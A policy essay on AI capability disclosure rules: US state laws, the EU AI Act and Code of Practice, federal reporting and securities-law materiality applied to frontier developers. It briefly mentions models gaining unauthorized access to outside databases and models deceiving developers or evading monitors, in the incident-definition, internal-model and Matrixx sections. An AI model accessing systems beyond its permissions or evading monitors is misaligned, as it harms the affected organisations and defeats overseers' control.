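Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, New York opened the portal where large developers must register by January 1 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

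The state fines are small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute every half hour. Bad publicity from a violation would probably cost a company more than the fine.

Coverage under the state laws is also hard to check because they apply above a compute threshold but don't require developers to report their compute totals, and outside estimates are too rough to settle close cases. A training run on 32,000 H100 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, could use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (90 days at 35% utilization), just under the threshold, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (120 days at 45%), well over it.

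California may make it easier for outsiders to verify which companies its law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and it must take such verification into account. The simplest solution would be to ask every company near the threshold for its compute total.

### What regulators get and what the public sees

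| Information | US states | EU regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At most, that a model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP; the total on request | At most, that a model exceeds a threshold |
| Parameters | No | On request | No |
| Training data | Not under these three laws | On request | EU summary of sources, with a very broad size band; a similar summary under a separate California law |
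| Test results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Detailed results | The state summaries, after any redaction; sometimes a high-level EU summary |
| Internal models | Summaries of risks from internal use | How the company uses each model it sells, and its plans for the next six months | No |

The EU can get far more of the figures that developers have stopped publishing. An annex to the AI Act lists what a developer must document, including the parameter count, the training compute and the type, origin and amount of data. Signatories to the Code agree in its transparency chapter to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request (European Commission, 2025). The AI Office could therefore track training compute over time in a way outsiders can't, but only if it asks every developer for the same figures. The Act doesn't require the office to publish them.

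EU law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the duty can apply before the model is finished. The hypothetical 100,000-chip run, at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, would pass that threshold on its fourth day. In practice the developer would know this before starting, so the notice should come at about the time training begins.

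The Code also requires developers to estimate, for each type of risk, when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Developers define the tiers themselves. They can give ranges or probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions. Forecasters would like to see these estimates, which are in effect capability forecasts by the people with the best data. The AI Office receives them without redactions within five business days of the company confirming its framework. The public gets a shortened version only where that is necessary for managing the risk, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

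EU Model Reports must also describe anything that materially changes the risk landscape. The Code's examples include new designs that greatly improve efficiency and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. Developers guard such methods closely, and the EU collects the descriptions confidentially.

The states collect no comparable technical facts. A transparency report under SB 53 gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their own framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could therefore comply without stating how many attempts, which tools or how much compute per answer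 it used for any test result. It could also leave out tests of general ability, which matter most for the capability trend but have no direct link to catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers. A company belongs on these lists only if it has started training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so observers will learn which companies have crossed that threshold, though not by how much or with which model. This will add almost nothing to what observers know about the best-known developers, but it could reveal a company that reaches the threshold without announcing it.

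Public information about data is slightly better. In the Commission's July 2025 template for the EU's public summary, developers choose one of three sizes for their text data: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, and frontier models probably all fall in the top one. Bands that each span a factor of two, like those suggested earlier for compute, would be far more useful. California's training-data law, which xAI is challenging in court, also allows general ranges.

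Incident reports will probably reveal little about capability trends because state laws define incidents so narrowly. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in losses. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into a company's database and did modest damage would usually fit none of these. The EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

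This gap matters because models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53. They think California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which is a good reason to judge it by what it collects. One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, a developer the law covers.

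### Federal reporting, tried and dropped

The United States briefly had a federal requirement to report compute. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP report their training activities, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. Companies with computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic) had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

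In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any activity above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. The reports and answers were not meant for the public, but they would have given the government advance notice of every large US training run, which no state law does.

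The bureau never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. A statute would have been harder to remove than an executive order, which a new president can cancel with a signature.

Federal policy has since relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. Until the White House releases it, outsiders can't know which tests the framework covers or who receives the results. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, by January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced, like any other pending bill.

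In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

Such a duty would fill a gap, because a company can meet the state laws' requirements on catastrophic risk from internal use without disclosing how much of its research AI does or how much faster its models are improving. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the full automation of AI research among the problems California still has to address.

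### Release, internal use or the calendar

The state transparency reports and the EU's first Model Report are due when a model reaches the market. Release is a convenient deadline because developers already publish documentation with new models, and the states let them use that documentation to comply. The release date is public, so a missing report is easy to notice. Outsiders can also try the model immediately and see whether the reported test scores look right.

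However, a model's release is a bad time to ask for careful work. Companies rush to launch models, so staff are under heavy pressure to finish anything that could delay a launch, even if quality suffers. Safety researchers often write these reports, which takes time away from their safety work. If the launch doesn't depend on the report, the report may be late, as Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 were.

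Release also comes late, when the developer may already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could misbehave with access to the company's own systems. Tying the duties to release may lead staff to treat a model as harmless until customers get it.

Some models never reach customers, so a rule that requires a report only when a model is released would provide no information about them. Llama 4 Behemoth is one example. This matters much more if AI research speeds up and a company's internal models become far more capable than its products. The rule could even make that more likely, because a company can avoid the report by not releasing the model.

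Starting the reporting duty when internal use begins would produce the earliest information, but there is often no clear first day because staff may try early versions during training. Requiring the report before use would increase the time pressure, because researchers want the new model immediately. Companies would also resist describing unannounced products, especially if their competitors didn't have to.

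Quarterly reports avoid most of these problems. They don't delay launches, and they cover every model the company is using, including those it doesn't plan to sell. They also provide figures at regular intervals, which observers need to plot a trend. The main drawback is that a developer that starts using a model the day after a report can go three months without disclosing it.

That delay matters little for tracking trends, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are currently rising by about 3.5 points every three months. But a report that arrives after a model has been in use for two months may be useless for preventing harm. Late reporting works for that purpose only if each new model is a modest step up from the last, so that safety measures designed for the old model still have some margin when the new one arrives.

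A sensible compromise would be quarterly reports plus an extra duty to report on unreleased models that are well ahead of anything the company sells. The duty could apply once staff have used such a model for a set time, and the company could have a few months to publish so that it doesn't give away a launch. "Well ahead" would need a numerical threshold, such as a gap on a standard index, because companies could otherwise stretch the definition without obviously breaking the rule.

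Existing laws already provide for some of what outside observers need. The frameworks that state laws require must describe how a company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but starting that use doesn't trigger a report. Summaries are also due every three months, but they cover only the company's risk assessments, and California lets the company choose a different schedule.

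An earlier version of California's SB 53 included internal models in the public disclosures, but amendments replaced these disclosures with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's yearly public report, due from January 2027, covers incidents but not these summaries. New York's yearly reports, due from 2028, and Illinois's, due from 2029, may include anything the state considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

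### What to ask about internal models

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code gives developers much guidance on what to say about internal use. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill that gap in their April 2026 framework. They suggest questions in four categories, of which these are the most specific:

| Category | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model score on public tests of AI research and coding? How is it related to released models? How far ahead is it in areas such as hacking? |
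| Usage | What tasks does it do? Does it work alone for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor it? Has anyone tested whether it can fool the monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? How does the company respond to worrying behavior? |

The first two categories matter most for capability trends. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They name two tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the best models may be approaching the maximum score on both. The 90-day limit is the stronger requirement because each company would decide for itself what counts as a major update.

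Their framework counts a model as internal if its developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition is better for tracking the automation of research, because a company that releases its best model immediately may still automate a great deal of research with it.

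But the definition doesn't fit well with the question about how a company's internal computing divides between internal and public models, because a released model that does AI research counts as both. The split would also hide growth, since a company could triple the computing it uses to run models for its own staff and still report the same 80-20 split. It would be better to ask for total internal computing, at least as a range.

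Charnock and colleagues take the risks of disclosure seriously. Disclosing a model's family could alert rivals to a training run long before the model is released, and a visible shift of computing toward internal research could push competitors to do the same. They propose giving such details first to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality, and publishing a summary later. They also point out that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. That was a voluntary decision about one model, but it shows that a developer can describe an unreleased model's capabilities without revealing how it was made.

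### A model used internally for five months

Suppose a developer starts the 90-day run on November 1, 2026. Its staff begin using the model on February 1, 2027, and customers get it on July 1. Suppose also that each version of the rule requires the same information, and that quarterly reports are due on the last day of the quarter.

| Date | Event | Release trigger | Internal-use trigger | Quarterly reports |
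|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1 | Training starts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| December 31 | Training continues | Nothing | Nothing | Compute so far, if the rule covers unfinished runs |
| February 1 | Internal use starts | Nothing | Test scores, training compute and planned uses | Nothing |
| March 31 | Two months of use | Nothing | Nothing new | Test scores, training compute and actual uses |
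| June 30 | Five months of use | Nothing | Nothing new | New test scores and the effect on research so far |
| July 1 | Release | Test scores, training compute and past uses | Nothing new | Nothing |

The internal-use trigger produces the earliest report, two months before the quarterly reports and five months before the report triggered by release. But on February 1 the developer can only say what it plans to do with the model. It can't yet report how often the model succeeds at real research tasks or how much faster the company is improving its models. The quarterly reports are the first to include that evidence.

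The result doesn't depend much on the dates. If a model is used internally for five months before release, the first quarterly report in that period always comes at least two months before release, and three and a half months before on average. A six-monthly report would fall within the five months only five times in six, and a yearly one less than half the time.

On June 30, an observer relying on release reports would be five months behind. At the trend rate, that is about six points on the Epoch index, or nearly a doubling of training compute. If progress had doubled in speed, the gap would be about 12 points.

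Under current law, the public would learn almost nothing until July 1. The Commission should know by November 18 that the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU report on the developer's previous model might describe how the developer's next models could differ, since the Code calls for plans covering six months. If the company kept to a quarterly schedule, California would receive a confidential summary of risks from internal use by the end of March, and New York and Illinois would get similar summaries. The full EU Model Report would be due on July 1, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

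The proposed 2024 Commerce rule would have required the earliest report. It covered plans for the next six months, so the developer would have had to report the run by mid-July 2026, nearly a year before release.

If AI progress speeds up, any fixed reporting interval becomes less adequate. If developers improve their models twice as fast, a quarter contains as much progress as six months did before, and a quarterly rule would need to require reports about every six weeks for each to cover the same amount of progress. New York's office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it may be able to respond without a new law.

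## Applying a securities-style materiality test to AI

The AI laws described above list the facts a developer must report, and anything not on the list can stay private. US securities law also applies a general test, under which a company must not mislead investors about any material fact, meaning one important enough to affect their decisions. An AI version could cover developments that nobody thought to list, such as a training method that makes the compute thresholds obsolete. But a company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material, and each company makes the first judgment about what is material. The test would therefore work much better as an addition to fixed reporting duties than as a replacement for them.

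### The reasonable investor and the total mix

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. TSC had asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National Industries, which already held 34% of its voting shares. A shareholder sued, complaining that TSC had left out facts about National's influence over the company. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court worried that this standard would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information.

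The Court also phrased the test as requiring a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. If analysts have already worked out that a company is losing its largest customer, omitting the loss from the annual report changes the mix very little.

Later courts described the reasonable investor in more detail. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, tells jurors to judge a statement by the circumstances when the company made it. The court's commentary adds that a fact can be material even if the share price didn't move immediately. Reasonable investors read carefully, take account of hedges and disclaimers, and discount corporate enthusiasm. When a case depends on highly technical information, the investors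 who sue must explain why a reasonable investor would have seen a meaningful difference between one set of technical facts and another.

### Likelihood, size and the lack of a cut-off

Many important facts concern events that may never happen. Basic Inc., an industrial company, falsely denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger. It argued that talks were immaterial until the companies agreed on a price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that cut-off and told courts to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. A 10% chance of a merger that would raise the share price by half is worth about 5% of the price, which most investors would want to know about. The Court didn't say how large the product of probability and magnitude has to be.

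The Court also refused to set a statistical cut-off in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of the company's sales. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so couldn't be material. The Court unanimously disagreed, partly because doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that had watched a model evade its monitors three times couldn't dismiss the incidents just because three cases prove little statistically.

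Accountants had treated errors below 5% as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, accepted 5% as a starting point but not as the only test. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or makes a company appear to meet a legal requirement that it has missed.

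### Silence and half-truths

None of these cases created a general duty to publish material facts. Such a duty has to come from elsewhere, usually SEC rules. *Too Big to Disclose* (Georgiev, 2017) quotes the broadest of these rules, which covers any known "trend, demand, commitment, event or uncertainty" reasonably likely to have a material effect on a public company's finances. Under SEC guidance from 1989, managers who can't tell whether a known trend will continue must assume that it will, then disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

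*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) shows how far this duty falls short of a general right to know. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, which the United Nations shipping agency had decided to restrict from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the restriction in its filings. In 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. An investor sued for fraud, arguing that Macquarie had broken the known-trends rule.

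The Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors can sue under the SEC rule against misleading statements over a half-truth, but not over pure silence, even if another rule required the company to speak. The Court's example of silence was a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, and its example of a half-truth was a child who tells them he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking the known-trends rule, and investors can sue over required facts missing from the registration documents for a share offering, such as those Anthropic filed in 2026.

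A law that borrowed only the ban on misleading statements would encourage developers to tell outside observers nothing about their internal models, because they could be sued over what a partial account left out but not for staying silent. To prevent this, the law would have to require quarterly reports that state all material facts. The half-truth rule would then cover whatever else developers chose to say.

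### Translating the test for AI

Applying a materiality test to AI first requires choosing whose decisions count. In a 2025 case about a drug company, the Ninth Circuit held that instructions regulators required the company to give healthcare providers weren't automatically relevant to investors. A test written for investors would therefore require an AI company to disclose facts that affect its value, and would cover facts about safety or the capability trend only when they also affect that value.

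One workable approach is to replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable official responsible for public safety. A fact would be material if such an official would probably consider it important in deciding whether, when or how to act. "The public" would be too vague an audience because its members make millions of different decisions. Officials make fewer, such as when to start writing a rule or whether to order an inspection, and a court could ask what would have changed those decisions. Forecasters would benefit indirectly, since officials rely on forecasts.

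The "total mix" part of the test is harder to apply to AI. An investor in a public company already has audited accounts, analysts' reports and a share price, so most new facts add little. An official following a frontier developer has test scores, rough estimates of compute and not much else, so almost any internal figure would alter the mix and count as material. A short list of regular disclosures would solve much of this problem. If a developer published its training compute and test results every quarter, a minor internal result would no longer alter the mix, and only more significant facts would meet the general test.

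People also start from different mixes of information. When METR published its finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he had expected fast progress and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Under the objective standard, a fact can be material even if the best-informed reader had already guessed it. A guess is also weaker evidence than confirmation from an evaluator with access to the company's data.

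Multiplying probability by magnitude works poorly for unlikely catastrophes, because a large enough harm can make even a tiny probability material. A one-in-a-million chance of $100 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million. Anybody can invent scenarios of that size, and a developer would have to report all of them. The known-trends rule, by contrast, requires too little disclosure. The SEC has placed its "reasonably likely" threshold below "more likely than not" but above "remote", and a 1% chance of disaster would probably count as remote.

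A rule for AI could drop the "reasonably likely" condition for severe harms but require some evidence for the probability, such as a test result, an incident or an estimate that the company uses in its own decisions. Developers could then leave out purely speculative harms but would have to disclose a 1% estimate that their own staff had written down. Some would respond by not writing estimates down. The remedy for that problem is a separate duty to make the estimate, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice to forecast when models will reach a higher risk tier.

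### An invented case

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion has said publicly that AI makes its models improve 1.2 times as fast as they otherwise would. Given new internal data, there is a 70% chance that this figure is right and a 30% chance that the true figure is 2.

An agency is preparing safeguards against a capability that would arrive in 24 months with no speed-up. It will arrive in 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 months if the public speed-up figure of 1.2 is right, and in 24 ÷ 2 = 12 months if the higher figure of 2 is right. The agency needs 15 months to prepare, or 10 if it spends an extra $500 million. Each month in which the capability exists without safeguards costs the public $2 billion.

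| Agency's choice | Cost if the factor is 1.2 (70%) | Cost if the factor is 2 (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare in 15 months | Nothing | $6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Prepare in 10 months | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

An agency that knew only the public figure would take 15 months, but if it also knew about the 30% chance, it would hurry and save $1.3 billion on average. The 30% chance is therefore clearly material to the agency. Hurrying would still save money on average at any probability above 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%.

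The developer would have to disclose the range, though, because an average would hide the 30% chance of arrival in 12 months. The expected arrival time is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 12 = 17.6 months. An agency given only this figure would think it had time to spare and would take the full 15 months.

Investors would see the same fact differently. If courts made the developer pay a tenth of the $6 billion, its expected bill would be 30% of $600 million, or $180 million. That is 0.045% of the company's value, and hardly any investor would care. But investors might care a great deal about the speed-up as good news. If improving twice as fast would make the company worth 10% more, a 30% chance of that is worth $12 billion. An investor test could therefore require the developer to disclose the speed-up, but for a reason unrelated to the agency's problem. It would not require disclosure of a dangerous capability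 that had no commercial upside.

### The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a real statement to try the test on, about the doubling threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 measures the doubling against the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. AI must be a plausible cause of the doubling, which the company can either observe or expect.

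In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences that METR's review revealed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

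The public sentence was literally true on that estimate. But Anthropic had chosen to speak about the factor, so under the logic of *Macquarie* the question is whether its statement was a half-truth.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5% of the threshold, well under the 5% rule of thumb accountants use. Under Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, a small difference can still matter if it decides whether a company has met a requirement. But nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough for 0.03 to matter. METR's main estimate a few months later had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The more important omission was Anthropic's own view that it might already have passed 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe 1.3 as easily as 1.97. A reader who took it to mean 1.5 would have expected a capability 24 months away on the old trend to arrive in 16 months, but at 1.97 it would arrive in just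 over 12.

Anthropic has a reasonable defense. It hedged publicly, writing in the report that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. It also disclosed that its clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A careful reader would have taken both as warnings. METR also agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so an official deciding whether to act against those models would probably have made the same decision either way.

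The hedge doesn't fully answer the complaint. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. Readers can learn from "less confident" that the estimate is uncertain, but not that it is right at the threshold. The policy's threshold also covers an expected doubling, so a company with an estimate just under two and better models on the way had good reason to address that possibility directly.

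The omitted sentence was very likely material to an official deciding when to prepare. Publishing it would have done Anthropic little harm, since "plausibly above two" does not reveal a method a rival could copy. A securities fraud claim would be much harder to establish, because it would also require proof that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The facts above establish neither. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it could presumably have blocked publication of the comparison.

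### The SEC's cyber-incident rule

The closest existing trial of this approach is the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents. Since late 2023, public companies have had to report a material incident on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The report must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the incident but can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response. The US attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe how they manage cyber risks in their annual reports.

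*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a Social Science Research Council policy brief by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), proposes copying this design with an AI-incident item on Form 8-K and a standing annual section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. Material incidents would include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and loss of access to another company's model.

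They think the cyber rule "seems to have worked", with faster and more comparable reports and companies putting more resources into security. The filed reports can support that, but they can't show how many incidents companies wrongly judged immaterial, because companies filed nothing about those. At first, some companies also used the new item to report incidents they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to stop, since investors could no longer tell which incidents were serious.

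The brief also credits strong enforcement for the results, so they are less certain to last. The following month, the SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds over its cybersecurity disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reports that lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement afterward, although the rule remained in force.

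The proposed AI version has a larger gap for tracking capabilities. Every incident on its list is something going wrong for a business, and a sudden jump in what a model can do isn't on it. Strauss and colleagues intend this, because they want disclosure to focus on economic effects in place of "an abstract AI capability". Their approach gives courts and investors something familiar to work with, but it would give forecasters very little unless it also included a capability event, such as the trigger suggested earlier for internal models well ahead of the company's products.

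It would also have missed the two companies that mattered most, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private when the brief came out and so didn't have to file these reports. In 2012, Congress made it easier to stay private by raising the limit on shareholders of record from 500 to 2,000 (or 500 who don't meet a test of income or wealth) and excluding employees paid in stock. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. The brief recommends reversing those changes. A law aimed at AI could more simply cover any company, public or private, that trains models above a compute threshold, as the state laws already do.

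### Big companies and small facts

Even among public companies, a materiality test misses more at larger ones. Georgiev points out that investors judge a fact against everything else about the company, so the larger the company, the larger a fact has to be to count as material. Microsoft bought Skype in 2011 for $8.5 billion, or 7.8% of its total assets. It was Microsoft's biggest deal up to then, but the company didn't file the agreement or report its key terms. Over ten years, Microsoft bought 76 private companies without disclosing any of the agreements, including two deals that led to $13 billion in write-offs. Google reported $12.3 billion of research and development spending for 2015 without breaking it down by project. Both companies presumably concluded that the details were immaterial, and Georgiev regards the omissions as perfectly legal.

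The cyber rule has the same weakness. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that a ransomware attack may not be material to a company large enough to withstand it. In the invented case above, the expected bill of $180 million was 0.045% of a $400 billion developer's value. The same bill would be 4.5% of a $4 billion developer's value, making it 100 times as important to that developer's investors even though the danger to the public is identical.

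This matters for AI because several leading developers are very large or belong to a very large parent company. A $100 million training run would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and it would be even less significant to Google. Georgiev adds that the relative test works as a subsidy for size, since large companies can keep secret what smaller competitors must reveal. In AI, the test would allow the most secrecy to the companies with the most capable models.

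His remedy is to keep the general test and add absolute dollar thresholds, which the SEC would update periodically. AI rules could similarly use absolute measures of capability and compute. Addressing disclosures to public officials instead of investors would also remove most of the problem, because officials have no reason to compare a danger with the company's revenue.

A public-safety version of the test would be harder to enforce through private lawsuits. Investors enforce much of securities law themselves because they have money at stake, measurable losses and lawyers willing to sue. It would be hard for anyone to show a court how much a developer's vague description of its research speed-up had harmed the public. Enforcement would therefore depend on a regulator with the staff and the will to bring cases.

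### Companies judging their own case

A developer that applies a materiality test decides whether its own bad news is important. Anthropic's August report shows how this can affect even a detailed voluntary disclosure. The company set the threshold, estimated where it stood relative to that threshold, and chose the public wording. According to The Next Web, it had also recently rewritten two of its thresholds. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the power to demand an outside audit of the reports but had not used it.

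Securities law has the same weakness and manages it with the threat of later review. Companies write down how they assessed an incident because an investigator may ask for their reasoning, and a court then judges the decision by what the company knew at the time. An AI rule could require the same kind of record. Such a record would have been useful in August, because the private and public reports stated the same conclusion with noticeably different confidence.

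An outside reader can also improve a disclosure before anyone goes to court. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such reviews depend on the company's cooperation unless the law provides for them. They can also come late. METR published its comparison of the two August versions in November, and the public had only one of those versions for the three months before that.

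### Boilerplate

Vague disclosure tests produce vague disclosures, because companies that fear lawsuits tend to list every risk they can think of, in wording that would suit any company. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that it would be easy to draft a risk disclosure that applied to 95% of companies, "but that doesn't really tell an investor all that much". In 2020, the SEC amended its rules to discourage generic risk factors. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) reports that the average number of risk factors per company still kept rising, reaching nearly 32 in 2023.

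AI disclosures already follow this pattern. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, named AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2024. They also cite a study that found such risk disclosures superficial. They collected 7,856 urgent filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025, and almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results.

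The obvious way to prevent boilerplate is to require numbers. A company can write "AI may significantly accelerate our research" without much thought, but "our central estimate is 1.9, and we think there is a 40% chance that it exceeds 2" takes more care because it can turn out to be badly calibrated. Developers will resist giving figures that a plaintiff can later quote against them. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation suggests protecting companies from some lawsuits so that they feel safe dropping useless risk factors. An AI rule could similarly protect honest estimates if the developer states its range and method.

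### Principles, checklists and fixed thresholds

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks the existing materiality test is enough. In a speech on March 4, 2026, described in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, he argued for the "minimum effective dose of regulation" that gets investors the information they need. Current rules already require a company to disclose AI developments that materially affect its results, risks or business. If every new technology leads to new disclosure requirements, he warned, "disclosure swiftly loses its discipline", and readers have to search through a mass of information for what matters.

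He was partly answering the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which had complained in December 2025 of inconsistent reporting on AI. The committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on the business. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned why companies that use AI differently should have to report on it in the same way. Commissioner Mark Uyeda cautioned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI".

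Atkins has a good case about the thousands of public companies that merely use AI. A bank and a shoe manufacturer have little reason to fill in the same AI disclosure form, and the worry about burying readers in trivia goes back to *TSC*. The case is much weaker for the handful of frontier developers. Readers of their disclosures want to compare the same few figures across companies and over time, and a principle that lets each company choose what to report will rarely produce comparable figures. Uyeda's warning is a reason to put public-safety disclosures in an AI law, where they don't have to be justified as investor protection.

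Securities law relies on checklists more than Atkins's speech suggests. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements, has more than 100 required items and runs to 300 pages. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation finds that most of these items apply whether or not the information is material. The committee wants to let companies leave out immaterial information, which would move the system in Atkins's direction. But it rejects a purely principles-based system in which each company chooses its own format and timing, because that would make companies harder for investors to compare.

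For AI, fixed triggers could handle the facts that observers already know they need:

- A training run above a set amount of compute.
- An internal model that scores more than seven points above the company's best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about six months of progress at the trend rate.
- An estimated research speed-up whose plausible range includes 2, even if the central estimate is lower.

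The last of these would have covered Anthropic's position in August without any argument over the difference between 1.97 and 2. But a developer can stop just short of a trigger, and a compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. The general test is useful mainly for those cases and for ones nobody has thought of yet. A developer that trained just under the compute threshold with a method ten times as efficient wouldn't set off a compute trigger, but it would struggle to deny that a reasonable official would want to know.

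## What the 2026 share-offering documents revealed about capabilities

In autumn 2026, Anthropic became the first leading US developer whose main business is AI to publish the documents for a share offering. They include good quarterly figures for its spending on computing and show that most of the computing goes to research, but they contain very little about what its models can do. The main exception is a paragraph that Anthropic rewrote in November to say that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

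### What a company has to file

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must register them with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The form contains the company's accounts, a description of its business and the risks to buyers. The company can submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic did on June 1, 2026. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company can't sell shares until the registration takes effect. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states.

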